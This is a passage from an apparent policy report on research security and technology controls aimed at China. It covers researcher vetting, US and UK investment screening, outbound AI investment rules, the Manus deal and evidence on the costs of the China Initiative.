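General rules are fairer in principle. A rule that names China puts an extra burden on people who have worked there honestly, and may encourage colleagues to treat a Chinese surname as a warning sign, a complaint critics also made about the US Justice Department's China Initiative. In practice the difference is smaller. James and colleagues found that officials and universities across Europe typically had China, Russia and Iran in mind. Applicants can also challenge a published list more easily than an unwritten suspicion.

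Rules that name specific organisations are much clearer. A small university can search a list in a minute, but it probably can't find out on its own whether a materials laboratory in Xi'an works for the Chinese navy. Swanström and Phachulia report that universities in all the countries they studied lack the staff and expertise for such judgements. When a government refuses to name any organisations, it leaves this work to universities, which know less than its intelligence services.

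General rules are harder to evade than lists, at least on paper. A listed institute can rename itself or send its money through a company in a third country, but a rule that requires every partner to disclose its owners and funders still applies. However, an assessor who has only the partner's website to go on is also easy to fool. In the CGTRI case, MI5's intelligence mattered more than the wording of any rule.

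Governments that avoid naming hostile countries often name friendly ones instead, as in the ATAS exemptions and the Horizon Europe clause. The Commission has also named China directly. Since 2023, organisations based there have been ineligible for Horizon Europe's "innovation actions", the projects closest to the market.

The most defensible arrangement is probably to apply the same disclosure rules to everyone and list particular institutions, with published reasons and a way to get off the list. This places the burden on organisations for their own conduct and spares most people who merely come from the same country. A listing still covers a whole university, so someone must be able to make exceptions. The Pentagon's research chief can waive the funding ban for an individual grant, but only if this serves US national security, so a harmless project does not automatically qualify.

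### Checking declarations against papers

Officials can check a declaration against the researcher's published papers. The Department of War treats foreign affiliations in publications, CVs or social media posts as possible signs of undue foreign influence. A database of papers lets a vetting office run the same check on thousands of people at once, but the results are easy to misread.

Suppose a search for researchers linked to both a restricted entity and an American university finds that half held the American affiliation for two years or less. Many of them may have come to the United States briefly to learn what they could and leave, or they may have had ordinary academic appointments, since many visiting fellowships last a year and many postdoctoral contracts last two. Telling these explanations apart requires the same percentage for foreign researchers at American universities who have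 no such ties. If 45% of that group also stay for two years or less, the 50% is unremarkable, but if only 20% do, the difference needs an explanation.

Publication records also give only a rough measure of how long a researcher stayed somewhere. Papers often appear a year or more after the work, and a researcher who spent four years in Boston but published only twice from there, 18 months apart, may look like a short-term visitor. Databases sometimes merge two people who share a common name, which can create a link to a restricted entity that neither of them has.

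An affiliation on a paper shows that the author claimed a connection with an institution when the paper came out. Comparing it with the author's disclosures can reveal an undeclared post. It doesn't show what the author worked on there, whether the institution paid the author, or whether the government had listed the institution at the time.

A university that checks its staff only when they apply for a grant may also miss short-term visitors who arrive after the award and leave before the next application. If short stays are as common as Digital Science found, checks on arrival will reach many people whom grant checks miss.

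### One physicist in four systems

Suppose a Chinese citizen worked as a paid researcher at a Chinese university until December 2023. The United States and Canada both list the university. She has no ties to it now, has never joined a talent programme and declares everything. In December 2026 she has job offers in all four places, each to lead a project to build more accurate superconducting qubits.

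She might not be allowed into the United States. A 2020 presidential proclamation suspends entry on student and exchange visas for Chinese graduate students and researchers with past or present ties to organisations that support military-civil fusion. If she enters on another kind of visa and applies to the Pentagon for funding, officials must require mitigation because her old post falls within the five-year window, but they could still fund her. At the National Science Foundation, the same post should not count as a current appointment, so the decision would depend mostly on how staff judge the uses of better qubits. Whatever either agency decides, she may still need a deemed export licence to see a company's confidential designs.

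Canada would treat her as eligible. Her field is on the sensitive list, but her affiliation has ended, and the rule requires both.

A German university could employ her on a restricted Horizon Europe quantum project, because the clause applies to the university. Some universities might never ask about her past, but one with a security office might keep her away from some of the equipment.

In Britain, the researcher would need clearance before she arrived if her subject were covered by the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS), and the Foreign Office could take her previous employer into account. The university would then do its own checks, perhaps with help from the government's Research Collaboration Advice Team.

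| System | How it treats the old post | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Pentagon | Counts for five years | Fundable with mitigation |
| United States, National Science Foundation | Not a current appointment | Depends on the project's foreseeable uses |
| Canada | Ignored once the tie has ended | Eligible |
| European Union | Horizon Europe clause doesn't cover it | Eligible through an EU university, which may do its own checks |
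| United Kingdom | Foreign Office may consider it before arrival | Clearance or refusal, then university checks |

A few changes to her history would produce odd results. If she had been a doctoral student at the listed university instead of an employee, the Pentagon would not count her time there as an affiliation, although she might have learned just as much. If she had left in 2021, her post would fall outside the five-year window. If she were an American citizen with the same career, she would not need ATAS clearance, but the Pentagon would still require mitigation.

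If she still held an unpaid honorary title at the university, Canada would refuse the grant until she gave up the title. The National Science Foundation would count it as a current appointment at a restricted entity. She could be prosecuted for leaving the title off her American forms, even though declaring it might only have led to a request that she resign.

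## Screening foreign investment and takeovers

Vetting a researcher achieves little if a foreign state can buy the researcher's company. An export licence covers particular items, such as a drawing or a machine. The buyer of a company also gets engineers who remember which designs failed, unpublished results, and control over what the laboratory works on next. Export rules still apply after the sale, so a Chinese owner of an American firm would need a licence to send controlled technology to China. But much of a young company's knowledge is not on any control list, and its staff can hardly refuse to answer their owner's questions.

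Governments use inward screening to check foreign investment in domestic companies, and outward screening to check domestic investment in a rival's industry, because investors may help to build technology that the rival's armed forces will use. The United States set up its inward screening committee in 1975 but did not limit outward investment until January 2025.

### How a US review works

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), chaired by the Treasury, brings together nine government departments and offices. It reviews takeovers, and smaller stakes in sensitive companies if the investor gets a board seat, access to unpublished technical information or a say in important decisions.

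Most filings are voluntary. They are mandatory for certain investments in companies that work with "critical technologies", which CFIUS defines by reference to export control lists. A manufacturer of controlled quantum computers is therefore covered, while a start-up that trains AI models may have nothing on those lists. Some deals backed by foreign governments also require a filing. The process then has up to five steps:

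1. The parties submit a short declaration or a full notice. CFIUS has 30 days to assess a declaration, after which it can clear the deal or ask for a notice.
2. A notice starts a review of up to 45 days.
3. If CFIUS needs more time, it opens an investigation of up to 45 more days, which it can extend by 15 in extraordinary circumstances.
4. If it finds a risk, it looks for conditions that would make the deal safe enough.
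5. If no conditions would work and the parties won't give up, it refers the deal to the president, who has 15 days to decide and must announce the decision.

The full screening process normally takes up to 105 days. In early December, the best open-weight AI model was only 93 days behind the frontier, so the wait could erase much of the lead a rival hoped to gain by buying an AI technique. The delay could also ruin a start-up that needs the investment.

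In 2025 CFIUS assessed 140 declarations and reviewed 207 notices. It cleared 15 of the notified deals subject to conditions. The parties abandoned seven others after CFIUS found no workable conditions or proposed some they would not accept, and the president prohibited two. Chinese investors filed 33 notices, more than investors from any other country, according to the law firm Wiley's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report*, but that figure counts refiled deals more than once. Chinese investors made only eight of the filings that involved critical technology companies, while Japanese investors made 20. Chinese buyers may have learned to avoid such companies, or may be gaining access to them in ways that don't lead to a filing.

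CFIUS also looks for deals that nobody reported. In 2025 it identified thousands of possible cases, investigated 90 and requested nine filings. A cleared deal is normally safe from another review, but an unreported one can be undone years later. One of the two presidential orders forced the Chinese-owned company Suirui to give up Jupiter Systems, an American maker of display systems, about five years after buying it.

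The conditions can limit which intellectual property the investor sees, restrict its contact with the company or require a government-approved security officer. By the end of 2025 CFIUS was monitoring 234 sets of conditions, and its agencies had made 40 site visits that year. Inspectors can check who has access to a server much more easily than what an engineer has told the new owner.

### What the 2026 strategy would add

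The White House wants to monitor certain "greenfield" investments, in which a foreign company builds a new site instead of buying an existing business. CFIUS generally can't review these, because there is no American company to acquire. But a foreign firm that opens a laboratory beside a university and hires the university's graduates may gain much of the tacit knowledge it would have got from a takeover. The White House also wants to widen CFIUS's powers over critical technologies, in consultation with Congress, and have agencies share more information about unreported deals.

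A planned US fast-track programme would give investors from allied countries easier treatment if they avoid partnerships with America's adversaries. CFIUS began a pilot in 2025 that collects information from foreign investors before they propose a deal. The full programme should start in 2027, according to *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* (Fitzgerald, 2026). This would give officials more time to review risky deals, provided they can tell who is behind an investment fund.

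### Britain's National Security and Investment Act

Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 came into force in January 2022. A buyer must get approval before acquiring more than 25% of a company in one of 17 sensitive sectors, and a deal completed without it is legally void. The sectors include AI, quantum technologies, and satellite and space technologies. The rules apply to buyers from every country, including Britain.

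Ministers can also "call in" deals that nobody had to report. They have six months from when they learn of a deal to do so, and no more than five years after its completion, according to DWF's *National security concerns lead to UK's first NSI Act acquisition block* (2022).

The Act covers assets as well as companies, and its definition of an asset includes "ideas, information or techniques" with economic value. Someone acquires an asset under the Act by gaining the right to use it, or to use it more than before. A licence from a university can therefore count as an acquisition even though the university still owns the invention.

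### The Manchester licence

The first deal that ministers blocked under the Act was a university licence. The University of Manchester had agreed to let Beijing Infinite Vision Technology use the intellectual property in two vision sensors, SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7. Each pixel in a SCAMP chip has its own small processor, so the chip can pick out an edge or a moving object quickly and with little power, without sending the image elsewhere for processing as an ordinary camera chip does. The licence would have let the company develop, manufacture and sell products based on the design.

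Stevens & Bolton's *First blocking of asset deal under NSI Act* (2022) explains that the university reported the agreement voluntarily, since reporting wasn't mandatory for a sale of rights to an asset rather than a stake in a company. The business secretary, Kwasi Kwarteng, prohibited the deal on 20 July 2022.

The UK government's *Publication of notice of final order* (2022) treats the licence as a "trigger event" under section 9(1) of the Act. The stated reasons are that the technology was dual-use, that it could be used to build defence or technological capabilities that might threaten Britain, and that the risk would arise once the intellectual property was transferred.

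The first reason is easy to accept, since a sensor that helps a robot navigate can also help a drone navigate. The notice contains no evidence about the buyer. According to DWF, the company's website described 3D images and virtual reality for cultural and commercial projects. Ministers may have had intelligence about the company. They may also have reasoned that military-civil fusion makes any Chinese licensee a risk, in which case few Chinese companies could license a good sensor from a British university.

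The order blocked the transfer of the right to make and sell the sensors, along with any unpublished designs and help the university would have provided. It could not undo what the Manchester researchers had already published about them. Manchester lost the deal because it asked, which gives other universities a reason not to ask. But a refusal at the start probably does less harm than an order to unwind a licence four years later.

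American law would have treated the licence differently. The table compares how each country's screening law treats several ways of getting the know-how behind such a sensor.

| What the foreign company does | Britain's Act | CFIUS |
|---|---|---|
| Buys most of a spin-off | Approval required in the 17 sectors; can be called in elsewhere | Can review; filing sometimes mandatory |
| Buys 10% and gets a board seat | Can be called in if this gives material influence | Can review if the company is sensitive |
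| Licenses the design | Can be called in | Generally not covered |
| Opens a laboratory nearby | Generally not covered | Generally not covered |
| Hires the chief designer | Not covered | Not covered |

In the United States, the government could block the licence only through export controls, and only if the design was controlled or the buyer or intended use required an export licence. The British Act lets ministers intervene before a technology is on any list, so universities can't look up in advance which licences ministers will object to.

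### American money in Chinese technology

President Biden ordered limits on outward investment in August 2023, and they took effect on 2 January 2025. They cover American investment in companies in or connected to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, that work on AI, quantum technology or semiconductors. Investors must report some deals to the Treasury and may not make others. The rules ban nearly all covered quantum computing investments, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026), while the treatment of semiconductors depends on the activity.

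For AI, the rule depends on what the system is for and how many computing operations its developer used to train it. In October 2026 the Treasury proposed to replace these tests with a ban on investing in any company that develops an AI system.

| What the Chinese company develops | Rule since January 2025 | October 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| AI intended for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Banned | Banned |
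| AI trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Banned | Banned |
| AI trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Banned | Banned |
| Other AI trained with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations | Report to Treasury | Banned |
| Other AI for cybersecurity or controlling robots | Report to Treasury | Banned |
| Other, smaller AI systems | No limit | Banned |

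The general threshold for a ban was too high to cover DeepSeek's V3, an important Chinese model. Training takes roughly 6*ND* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. V3 used 37 billion parameters per token and 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a third of the threshold. If nothing else had triggered the ban, an American could have invested in DeepSeek by filing a report.

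Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) explains that the Treasury dropped the thresholds because AI is advancing too fast for one number to identify the advanced models. A lower number would soon have had the same problem. But the proposed definition covers anything that runs on a model, including industrial robots and self-driving cars, so the ban would reach many companies with no obvious military importance.

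The programme rested on Biden's executive order, which a later president could have revoked, until the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act became law on 18 December 2025 and gave it express authority from Congress. The Act changed nothing immediately, according to HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026), but requires new rules by March 2027. These will extend the programme to other countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea, and add supercomputing and hypersonic systems. The Treasury also wants to add biotechnology. The programme does not treat space as a separate sector, but the proposed semiconductor rules would ban investment in radiation-hardened chips, which satellites need.

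Congress authorised $150 million a year for two years for the outbound investment programme, more than three times CFIUS's budget of about $45 million, according to Clifford Chance's *The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act* (2025). The Treasury received only about 100 reports in the programme's first 21 months, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026).

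### Does China need the money?

Supporters of these limits argue that investors provide more than money. The Treasury refers to "intangible benefits" that help companies succeed. An experienced investor may recruit managers, find customers and warn a founder about mistakes that other start-ups have made. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, argues that "capital can accelerate military-relevant capabilities just as surely as technology transfer can" (quoted in Wiseman and Tang, 2026, *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*).

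But China has plenty of its own capital. A Chinese hedge fund run by DeepSeek's founder paid for DeepSeek's early models. In 2025 Beijing announced a state-backed venture fund meant to raise about 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion) over 20 years for fields including AI and quantum technology. If American investors stay away from a promising Chinese AI company, someone else will probably fund it.

This reply is convincing about the money, so the limits have to be justified by the know-how. In its first penalty, for example, the Treasury fined the American company Amidi $200,000 in October 2026 for not reporting that a Chinese fund it controlled had put $92,478 into Noematrix, a Shanghai robotics company (*Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026)). Noematrix could easily have found that money elsewhere. But Amidi is the parent of Plug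 and Play, which introduces start-ups to large companies and investors, and those introductions could be worth far more than the stake.

Even this know-how is less scarce than it was. Sequoia Capital's Chinese arm became an independent firm, HongShan, in 2023 and took years of American-style investing experience with it. The argument is also weaker for passive investors, who give no advice. The Treasury's proposal partly reflects this by exempting investments of $50,000 or less and many purchases of publicly traded shares.

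American limits can also put Americans at a disadvantage. Under the proposal, an American executive at a foreign company would have to report any notifiable Chinese deal they knowingly direct, so the company might give the job to a non-American. Rhodium Group expects Washington to press its trading partners to adopt similar rules, partly to reduce this problem.

### China stops the sale of Manus

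China also screens deals to keep technology from leaving. The start-up Butterfly Effect, which had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, developed Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as market research by itself. In May 2025 the company raised $75 million in a round led by the American investor Benchmark. It then closed its Chinese offices and moved to Singapore, which helped it avoid US limits on investing in Chinese AI, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026).

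In late December 2025, Meta bought Manus for more than $2 billion. Chinese authorities soon opened an investigation, and in 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, ordered Meta to undo the purchase on national security grounds. Meta maintained that the deal "complied fully with applicable law" (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026).

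Meta nevertheless complied with China's order, and by 12 June it had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus (Lee, 2026, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*). On 11 August Manus announced that it would become independent again and delete some users' data from the period since 29 December, the date of the purchase.

Manus remained within reach of both the US and Chinese governments after it moved to Singapore. The US Treasury had examined Benchmark's investment but struggled to justify its review, according to Rhodium Group. The Treasury's October proposal would cover a company registered anywhere if a Chinese person or body can direct its management, or if its main business activities are in China. The Chinese government blocked the sale of Manus despite its registration in Singapore. A founder with Chinese roots may therefore need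 to satisfy the US government when raising American money and the Chinese government when selling to an American buyer.

The order came too late to fully prevent a transfer, because Meta had owned Manus for more than five months by the time Lee reported the break. Manus can delete data and Meta can return code, but Meta's engineers will remember what they learned from their colleagues at Manus.

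## What the controls cost and whether they work

Western governments have difficulty measuring whether their own controls work, just as China's government can't measure what Meta's engineers learned from Manus. A control succeeds if it delays a rival's progress to some capability by long enough to justify the cost. If the rival reaches the capability in month *C* with the control, and would have reached it in month *U* without it, the delay is *C* − *U*. Outsiders can't measure this delay directly because nobody can observe *U*, although they can often observe *C*.

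*U* is hard even to estimate. Nobody can observe what a visitor who was refused entry would have copied, and most visitors would have copied nothing. Rivals also make progress on their own. China overtook the United States in the number of scientific articles published around 2020 and now publishes almost twice as many, according to the Quincy Institute, an American think tank. A control could hold Chinese researchers back by a year in some field while their output kept rising.

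The money spent on controls is easier to count. In *Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem* (2026), Cole Donovan, who used to handle research security at the White House science office, cites an estimate by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government. A controlled or classified research programme with a budget of $1 million to $3 million a year might need about as much again for secure buildings and compliance staff. Ordinary disclosure forms cost far less. The greater burden of ordinary vetting is probably what researchers stop doing because of it.

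### The China Initiative

The best-documented American attempt to stop transfers through the courts is the China Initiative, which the Justice Department ran from November 2018 to February 2022. *The China Initiative must end* (Thorp, 2022) reports that the department believed it had significant evidence of Chinese economic espionage, and that Jeff Sessions, the attorney general who launched the initiative, included universities and research institutions among the targets.

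The Justice Department never defined a China Initiative case, so counts differ. MIT Technology Review found 77 cases, of which 23 concerned research integrity, mostly undeclared ties to China, and 12 concerned economic espionage or trade secret theft. Bloomberg News examined the 50 indictments on the department's web page in late 2021. In 38% of them, prosecutors accused academics of fraud for hiding Chinese ties. About a fifth concerned economic espionage, and only three alleged that secrets had reached Chinese agents. Prosecutors had dropped nearly half of the fraud cases against academics. A separate tally of 28 prosecutions included eight convictions or guilty pleas. Four of the eight defendants were professors of Chinese descent, none of whom was convicted of espionage or theft.

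Two of the failed prosecutions became famous. Prosecutors accused Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, of hiding a Chinese university post from NASA. FBI agents had watched him for 21 months without finding any espionage. His first trial ended without a verdict, and in September 2021 a judge acquitted him because "no rational jury" could find that he had schemed to defraud the agency. Police arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, in January 2021 over undeclared Chinese contracts and appointments. His laboratory closed and his research group broke up. Prosecutors dropped all the charges a year later.

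Matthew Olsen, the assistant attorney general for national security, ended the Justice Department's China Initiative on 23 February 2022. He said that grouping cases under that name had "helped give rise to a harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to cases involving China, or viewed people with Chinese ties differently. He did not dismiss the threat, and promised to keep prosecuting espionage.

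Thorp, who edits the *Science* journals, concluded that the programme had found very little evidence of stolen trade secrets. This is a fair reading of the cases against academics. Those cases are weaker evidence about espionage in general because spying takes longer to investigate than a false statement on a form, a point made by Andrew Lelling, a former US attorney in Boston. The department also won espionage cases in these years, including the one against Xu Yanjun.

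The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, began its own investigations in 2018. Donovan reports that 119 scientists lost their jobs, almost half of those investigated. According to *Pandora's Box*, the agency's director, Monica Bertagnolli, acknowledged in 2024 that government actions had created a "difficult climate" for Asian colleagues.

### Fear among scientists of Chinese descent

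*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% now wanted to avoid applying. Most of that group feared legal liability for a mistake on a form, so the disclosure rules were frightening people who had no wish to conceal anything.

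The sample was not random because no list of these scientists exists, and people with a grievance are more likely to answer. Xie and colleagues warn that the likely biases exaggerate the harm. The survey also has no earlier round or comparison group. Some of the fear had other causes, since 83% of respondents had been insulted outside work in the previous year.

Scientists who consider leaving may not go. Xie and colleagues used the affiliations on 2.3 million papers to track scientists who returned to China. The yearly number of junior returnees was four to five times its 2005–2010 level by 2018 and, except in the life sciences, five to six times that level by 2021. The rise had begun long before the China Initiative, and the returnees were still a very small share of Chinese-American scientists.

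### Measuring lost research

Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, used a stronger design. They compared 35,140 American life scientists who had published with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 whose foreign co-authors were all elsewhere. The method, called difference-in-differences, estimates the effect as

(*A*<sub>1</sub> − *A*<sub>0</sub>) − (*B*<sub>1</sub> − *B*<sub>0</sub>)

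Here *A* is the average logarithm of citations for scientists with Chinese co-authors and *B* is the average for the others, before (0) and after (1) the NIH investigations began. Citations fell in both groups because recent papers have had less time to be cited. The average fell by 0.96 in the first group and 0.87 in the second, so scientists with Chinese co-authors lost roughly 9% more. After adjusting for earlier productivity and ethnicity, Jia and colleagues put the extra loss at 10.5%, while the number of papers hardly changed.

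The 10% loss matters more because the group included many of the most cited scientists and received about 60% of the sample's citations before 2019. On the study's more cautious estimate of about 8%, the loss would equal nearly 5% of the whole sample's citations.

Jia and colleagues acknowledge that fewer citations don't necessarily mean worse science, because other researchers may have become less willing to cite the scientists in the study. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence for this. It found that scientists in China began to cite American research less, which would probably hurt Americans with Chinese colleagues most.

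*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) matched 6,926 American scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 similar scientists who had worked only with other countries. After 2019 the first group received 17.5% less federal funding a year than the second. By the end of 2021, 8% of the first group had stopped publishing, compared with 5% of the second.

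Many of the scientists changed topics, which protected their funding in less sensitive fields but not in fields such as nanotechnology and electronic sensors. Agencies may have rejected more of their applications, or the scientists may have applied less often, as Xie's survey suggests.

Flynn and colleagues also found that ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programmes and 4% less likely to stay after graduating. The output of ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States fell by 8% to 11%. The estimate in an earlier version of the study was a fall of up to 6%, according to Fortune (2024), so the estimate depends quite heavily on the data and method.

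### Ruling out the pandemic and visa rules

Comparing two groups removes the effects of anything that hit both equally, such as the closure of American laboratories in 2020. It doesn't remove the effects of problems specific to China, which kept its borders nearly shut until January 2023. Those border restrictions must have hurt scientists with Chinese partners more than those with German ones.

Jia and colleagues found that the decline began in 2019, before the pandemic, and was larger in fields that depend more on NIH money. China's border policy can't easily explain these findings. The decline was also larger in fields with more US–China collaboration, but closed borders could also have caused that.

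The effect of visa changes is harder to separate from that of the investigations. In 2018 the United States shortened visas for some Chinese graduate students in sensitive fields, and in 2020 it barred many with ties to military-civil fusion. Scientists with partners in China probably recruit more students there, so the studies count students lost to visa changes as part of the effect of the investigations. Flynn and colleagues argue that formal policy changes alone can't explain their results, and they also blame perceived hostility.

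| Study | Comparison group | Separates the pandemic? | Separates visa changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, survey | None | No | No |
| Jia and colleagues | Scientists with other foreign partners | Partly | No |
| Li and colleagues | Matched scientists with other foreign partners | Partly | No |
| Flynn and colleagues, first version | Yes | Yes, since it covers 2016–2019 | Partly |
| Wagner | None | No | No |

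The dates of Flynn's first version come from the South China Morning Post. The 2020 visa ban depends on which Chinese organisation an applicant has ties to, so researchers could test the rules more precisely by comparing applicants from affected universities with similar applicants from unaffected ones. Both groups lived through the same pandemic, so it would be less likely to distort the comparison.

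### Britain's chilling effect

In September 2026 a University of Manchester report found that tighter research security measures can have a "chilling effect" on collaboration, according to Times Higher Education. The Manchester Institute of Innovation Research's *Building resilience in international research collaboration* describes how the team used publication records to find British academics who work with foreign partners, ran a large survey of them and interviewed some in depth.

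This is a good way to learn how academics see the rules, but it can't establish how much research Britain has lost. The sample includes only people who already publish with foreign co-authors, so it leaves out anyone the rules discouraged from starting. The British evidence supports the American finding that caution spreads, but it doesn't measure the effect on output.

Caution can spread well beyond sensitive work. *The China Penalty Is Quietly Reshaping American Science*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, summarises an experiment in which American scientists and policymakers judged a research collaboration with either China or Germany. Among 1,249 policymakers and foreign policy experts, 28% gave unconditional support to the Chinese version and 68% to the German one. The gap appeared in environmental science as well as robotics. The experiment measured attitudes,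 not actual grant decisions, but the respondents are the kinds of people who write the rules.

British universities also risk losing fee income. RUSI puts Chinese students' fees at about 10% of the income of the Russell Group of large research universities. If stricter vetting or a political dispute reduced the number of Chinese students, the universities would bear the loss, although the whole country would get the security benefit. RUSI therefore wants the government to compensate universities that take specific measures to manage the risk.

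### Did sensitive collaboration fall?

Wagner found that the share of Chinese papers with foreign co-authors fell less in sensitive fields than in health fields from 2018 to 2025. The share fell by 3 to 6 percentage points in fields such as computer science, physics and engineering, and by 8 to 24 points in psychology, nursing, dentistry and other health fields. If controls on collaboration were working as intended, joint research should have fallen most in the sensitive fields.

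Wagner attributes this to scientists putting up with extra trouble for valuable partners and dropping less valuable ones. If so, the controls mostly end the partnerships that security officials care about least. But a falling share does not necessarily mean less collaboration. By Wagner's counts, China's internationally co-authored papers rose from about 140,000 to 230,000 a year, while its purely domestic papers grew faster. The health fields may have changed most because China expanded its own medical research.

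Wagner's paper is a conference draft. Wagner reports that China's total output grew by 54%, but the counts in the draft rise from 604,000 to 1.31 million, an increase of 117%. Wagner also says that the data can't show whether a particular policy caused any change.

Wagner also suspects that some authors now describe sensitive work in safer words. In a sample of computer science papers from before and after 2018, "cryptography" became 63% rarer in papers with a Chinese affiliation and only 6% rarer worldwide. But "drone" became more than seven times as common in the Chinese-affiliated papers, and sensitive terms as a group rose faster there than elsewhere, which is hard to explain if authors were trying to make their work look harmless.

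The Strategist's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* reports a clear fall in American–Chinese collaboration on critical technologies after 2019. Wagner counted China's partners in all countries, so both results can be correct. Chinese scientists may have replaced some American co-authors with Europeans or others. If so, American controls would have deprived American scientists of partners without harming China much.

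### Signs of delay

None of these studies measures whether China reached a military or commercial capability later than it otherwise would have. The closest evidence is about Chinese research. After 2018, the average quality of papers by Chinese researchers who had previously written with Americans fell, especially in fields that Americans had dominated. Jia and colleagues also found that the fields most affected by the NIH investigations grew more slowly in both China and the United States. Flynn and colleagues, however, found no fall in productivity among researchers in China comparable to the one in the United States.

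Chinese science still gains from foreign partners. Wagner reports that from 2018 to 2022 China's papers with foreign co-authors received 72% to 86% more citations than the world average for their fields, while its domestic papers reached the average only around 2024 or 2025. Cutting China off from strong partners could therefore slow its research. But stronger scientists also attract foreign partners more easily, so the partnerships explain only part of the difference.

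*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) examines how American restrictions may have changed Chinese AI development. It measures how often programmers copied software projects for language models on GitHub, a code-sharing site, around four American policy decisions between 2022 and 2024. After the decisions, copying rose by 0.143 copies per project per week in the group it associates with China, and by 0.012 in the American group. Chinese researchers also increased their work on methods that need less computing power, relative to American researchers.

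Jin and colleagues present this as an association, and there are good reasons not to treat it as causal. They infer a programmer's country from the time of day, counting everything up to hour 17 as Chinese. If the clock is GitHub's usual universal time, this includes most of the European working day. DeepSeek also released V3 during the five weeks after the December 2024 chip controls, and that release alone could have increased copying sharply.

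If the association is causal, the controls would have encouraged Chinese developers to build on open models and use less computing power, which makes future chip controls less effective. The controls could still have delayed China's best models. China's lag behind the best American models might be shorter without them, but nobody can say by how much, because distillation and Chinese engineers' own work also affect the lag.

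### Qian Xuesen

Critics of exclusion often cite Qian Xuesen, who came from China to study in the United States in 1935, helped to found NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and advised the American armed forces on rockets. In 1950 the government accused him of communist sympathies and withdrew his security clearance. When he tried to leave for China, officials detained him, then kept him in the country for five years, partly so his knowledge would go out of date. He left in 1955, after talks in which China released captured American airmen, and soon took charge of China's new missile programme.

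Donovan uses the case to argue that excluding people can give a rival their talent. When an agency refuses to fund a scientist on security grounds, the scientist still has the idea and now has a reason to take it elsewhere. This is plausible, and Qian is a very clear example. He had applied for American citizenship in 1949 and might well have stayed.

Even so, we can't tell from this case how much exclusion speeds up a rival. The Soviet Union also supplied China with missiles, drawings and advisers in the late 1950s, and the first missile China built was a copy of a Soviet one. Many other foreign-trained Chinese scientists worked on the programme. Qian probably saved China years, but it would surely have built missiles without him.

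Relying on Qian's case also creates a selection problem, because people remember him for how badly his expulsion turned out for the United States. A physicist who lost a clearance in 1950 and taught in Ohio for the next 30 years wouldn't be remembered as a warning, and neither would a spy whom officials removed in time. To estimate the effect of exclusion, a researcher would need to know how many excluded scientists went on to help a rival, and how many similar scientists did so without being excluded.

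Donovan's second example is Erdal Arıkan, a Turkish engineer whose error-correcting codes became part of 5G. Arıkan left the United States for lack of research support, and the Chinese company Huawei later built on his work. His case supports funding theoretical research, but it isn't evidence about security exclusions. He also published the codes openly, so Huawei's engineers could have read about them wherever he lived.

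Recent cases are closer to Qian's. Song-Chun Zhu, who directed an AI and computer vision centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, returned to China and now heads an AI institute at Peking University. An article widely shared on Chinese social media thanked Donald Trump for sending such people home. But China was also offering generous funding, and Zhu might have gone anyway.

### The defenders' reply

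Defenders of the controls consider this evidence one-sided. A professor who loses a grant can answer a survey or talk to a journalist, but an official who stops a transfer often can't say so without revealing how. Researchers can roughly estimate how many papers went unwritten because of the controls, but they have no data on how many thefts the controls prevented.

In the CGTRI case, MI5 says Chinese intelligence secretly funded projects involving British academics. Before MI5 published its alert, a study of British science would have counted any papers from those projects as successful international collaboration. Some of the lost papers in the American studies may likewise have been work that was worth preventing.

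Defenders also argue that weak security makes partners less willing to share. A company won't lend its unpublished chip design to a laboratory that leaks, and an ally won't share its best work with a country that can't protect it. The American quantum rule rewards trusted partners by easing exports to countries with equivalent controls. ISDP (2026) argues that governments should stop describing openness and security as a trade-off, because this leads researchers to see security only as an obstacle.

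The argument about trust is persuasive for laboratories that handle secrets, but much less so for a department that publishes everything. The argument from secrecy explains why the public sees so few successes, but the public would see just as few if the controls achieved nothing. The secrecy argument is also weak for the China Initiative, because prosecutors had to present their evidence in open court.

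People with security clearances could determine more about the controls' costs and results than outsiders can. Donovan wants an independent analysis of costs and benefits before the US government adds new rules, and suggests that Congress's auditors compare the results of existing programmes with their cost. Some of the responsible officials currently can't make that comparison themselves. According to Donovan, one co-chair of the government's research security subcommittee lacked the access needed to read relevant intelligence.

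### How much each field relies on foreign researchers

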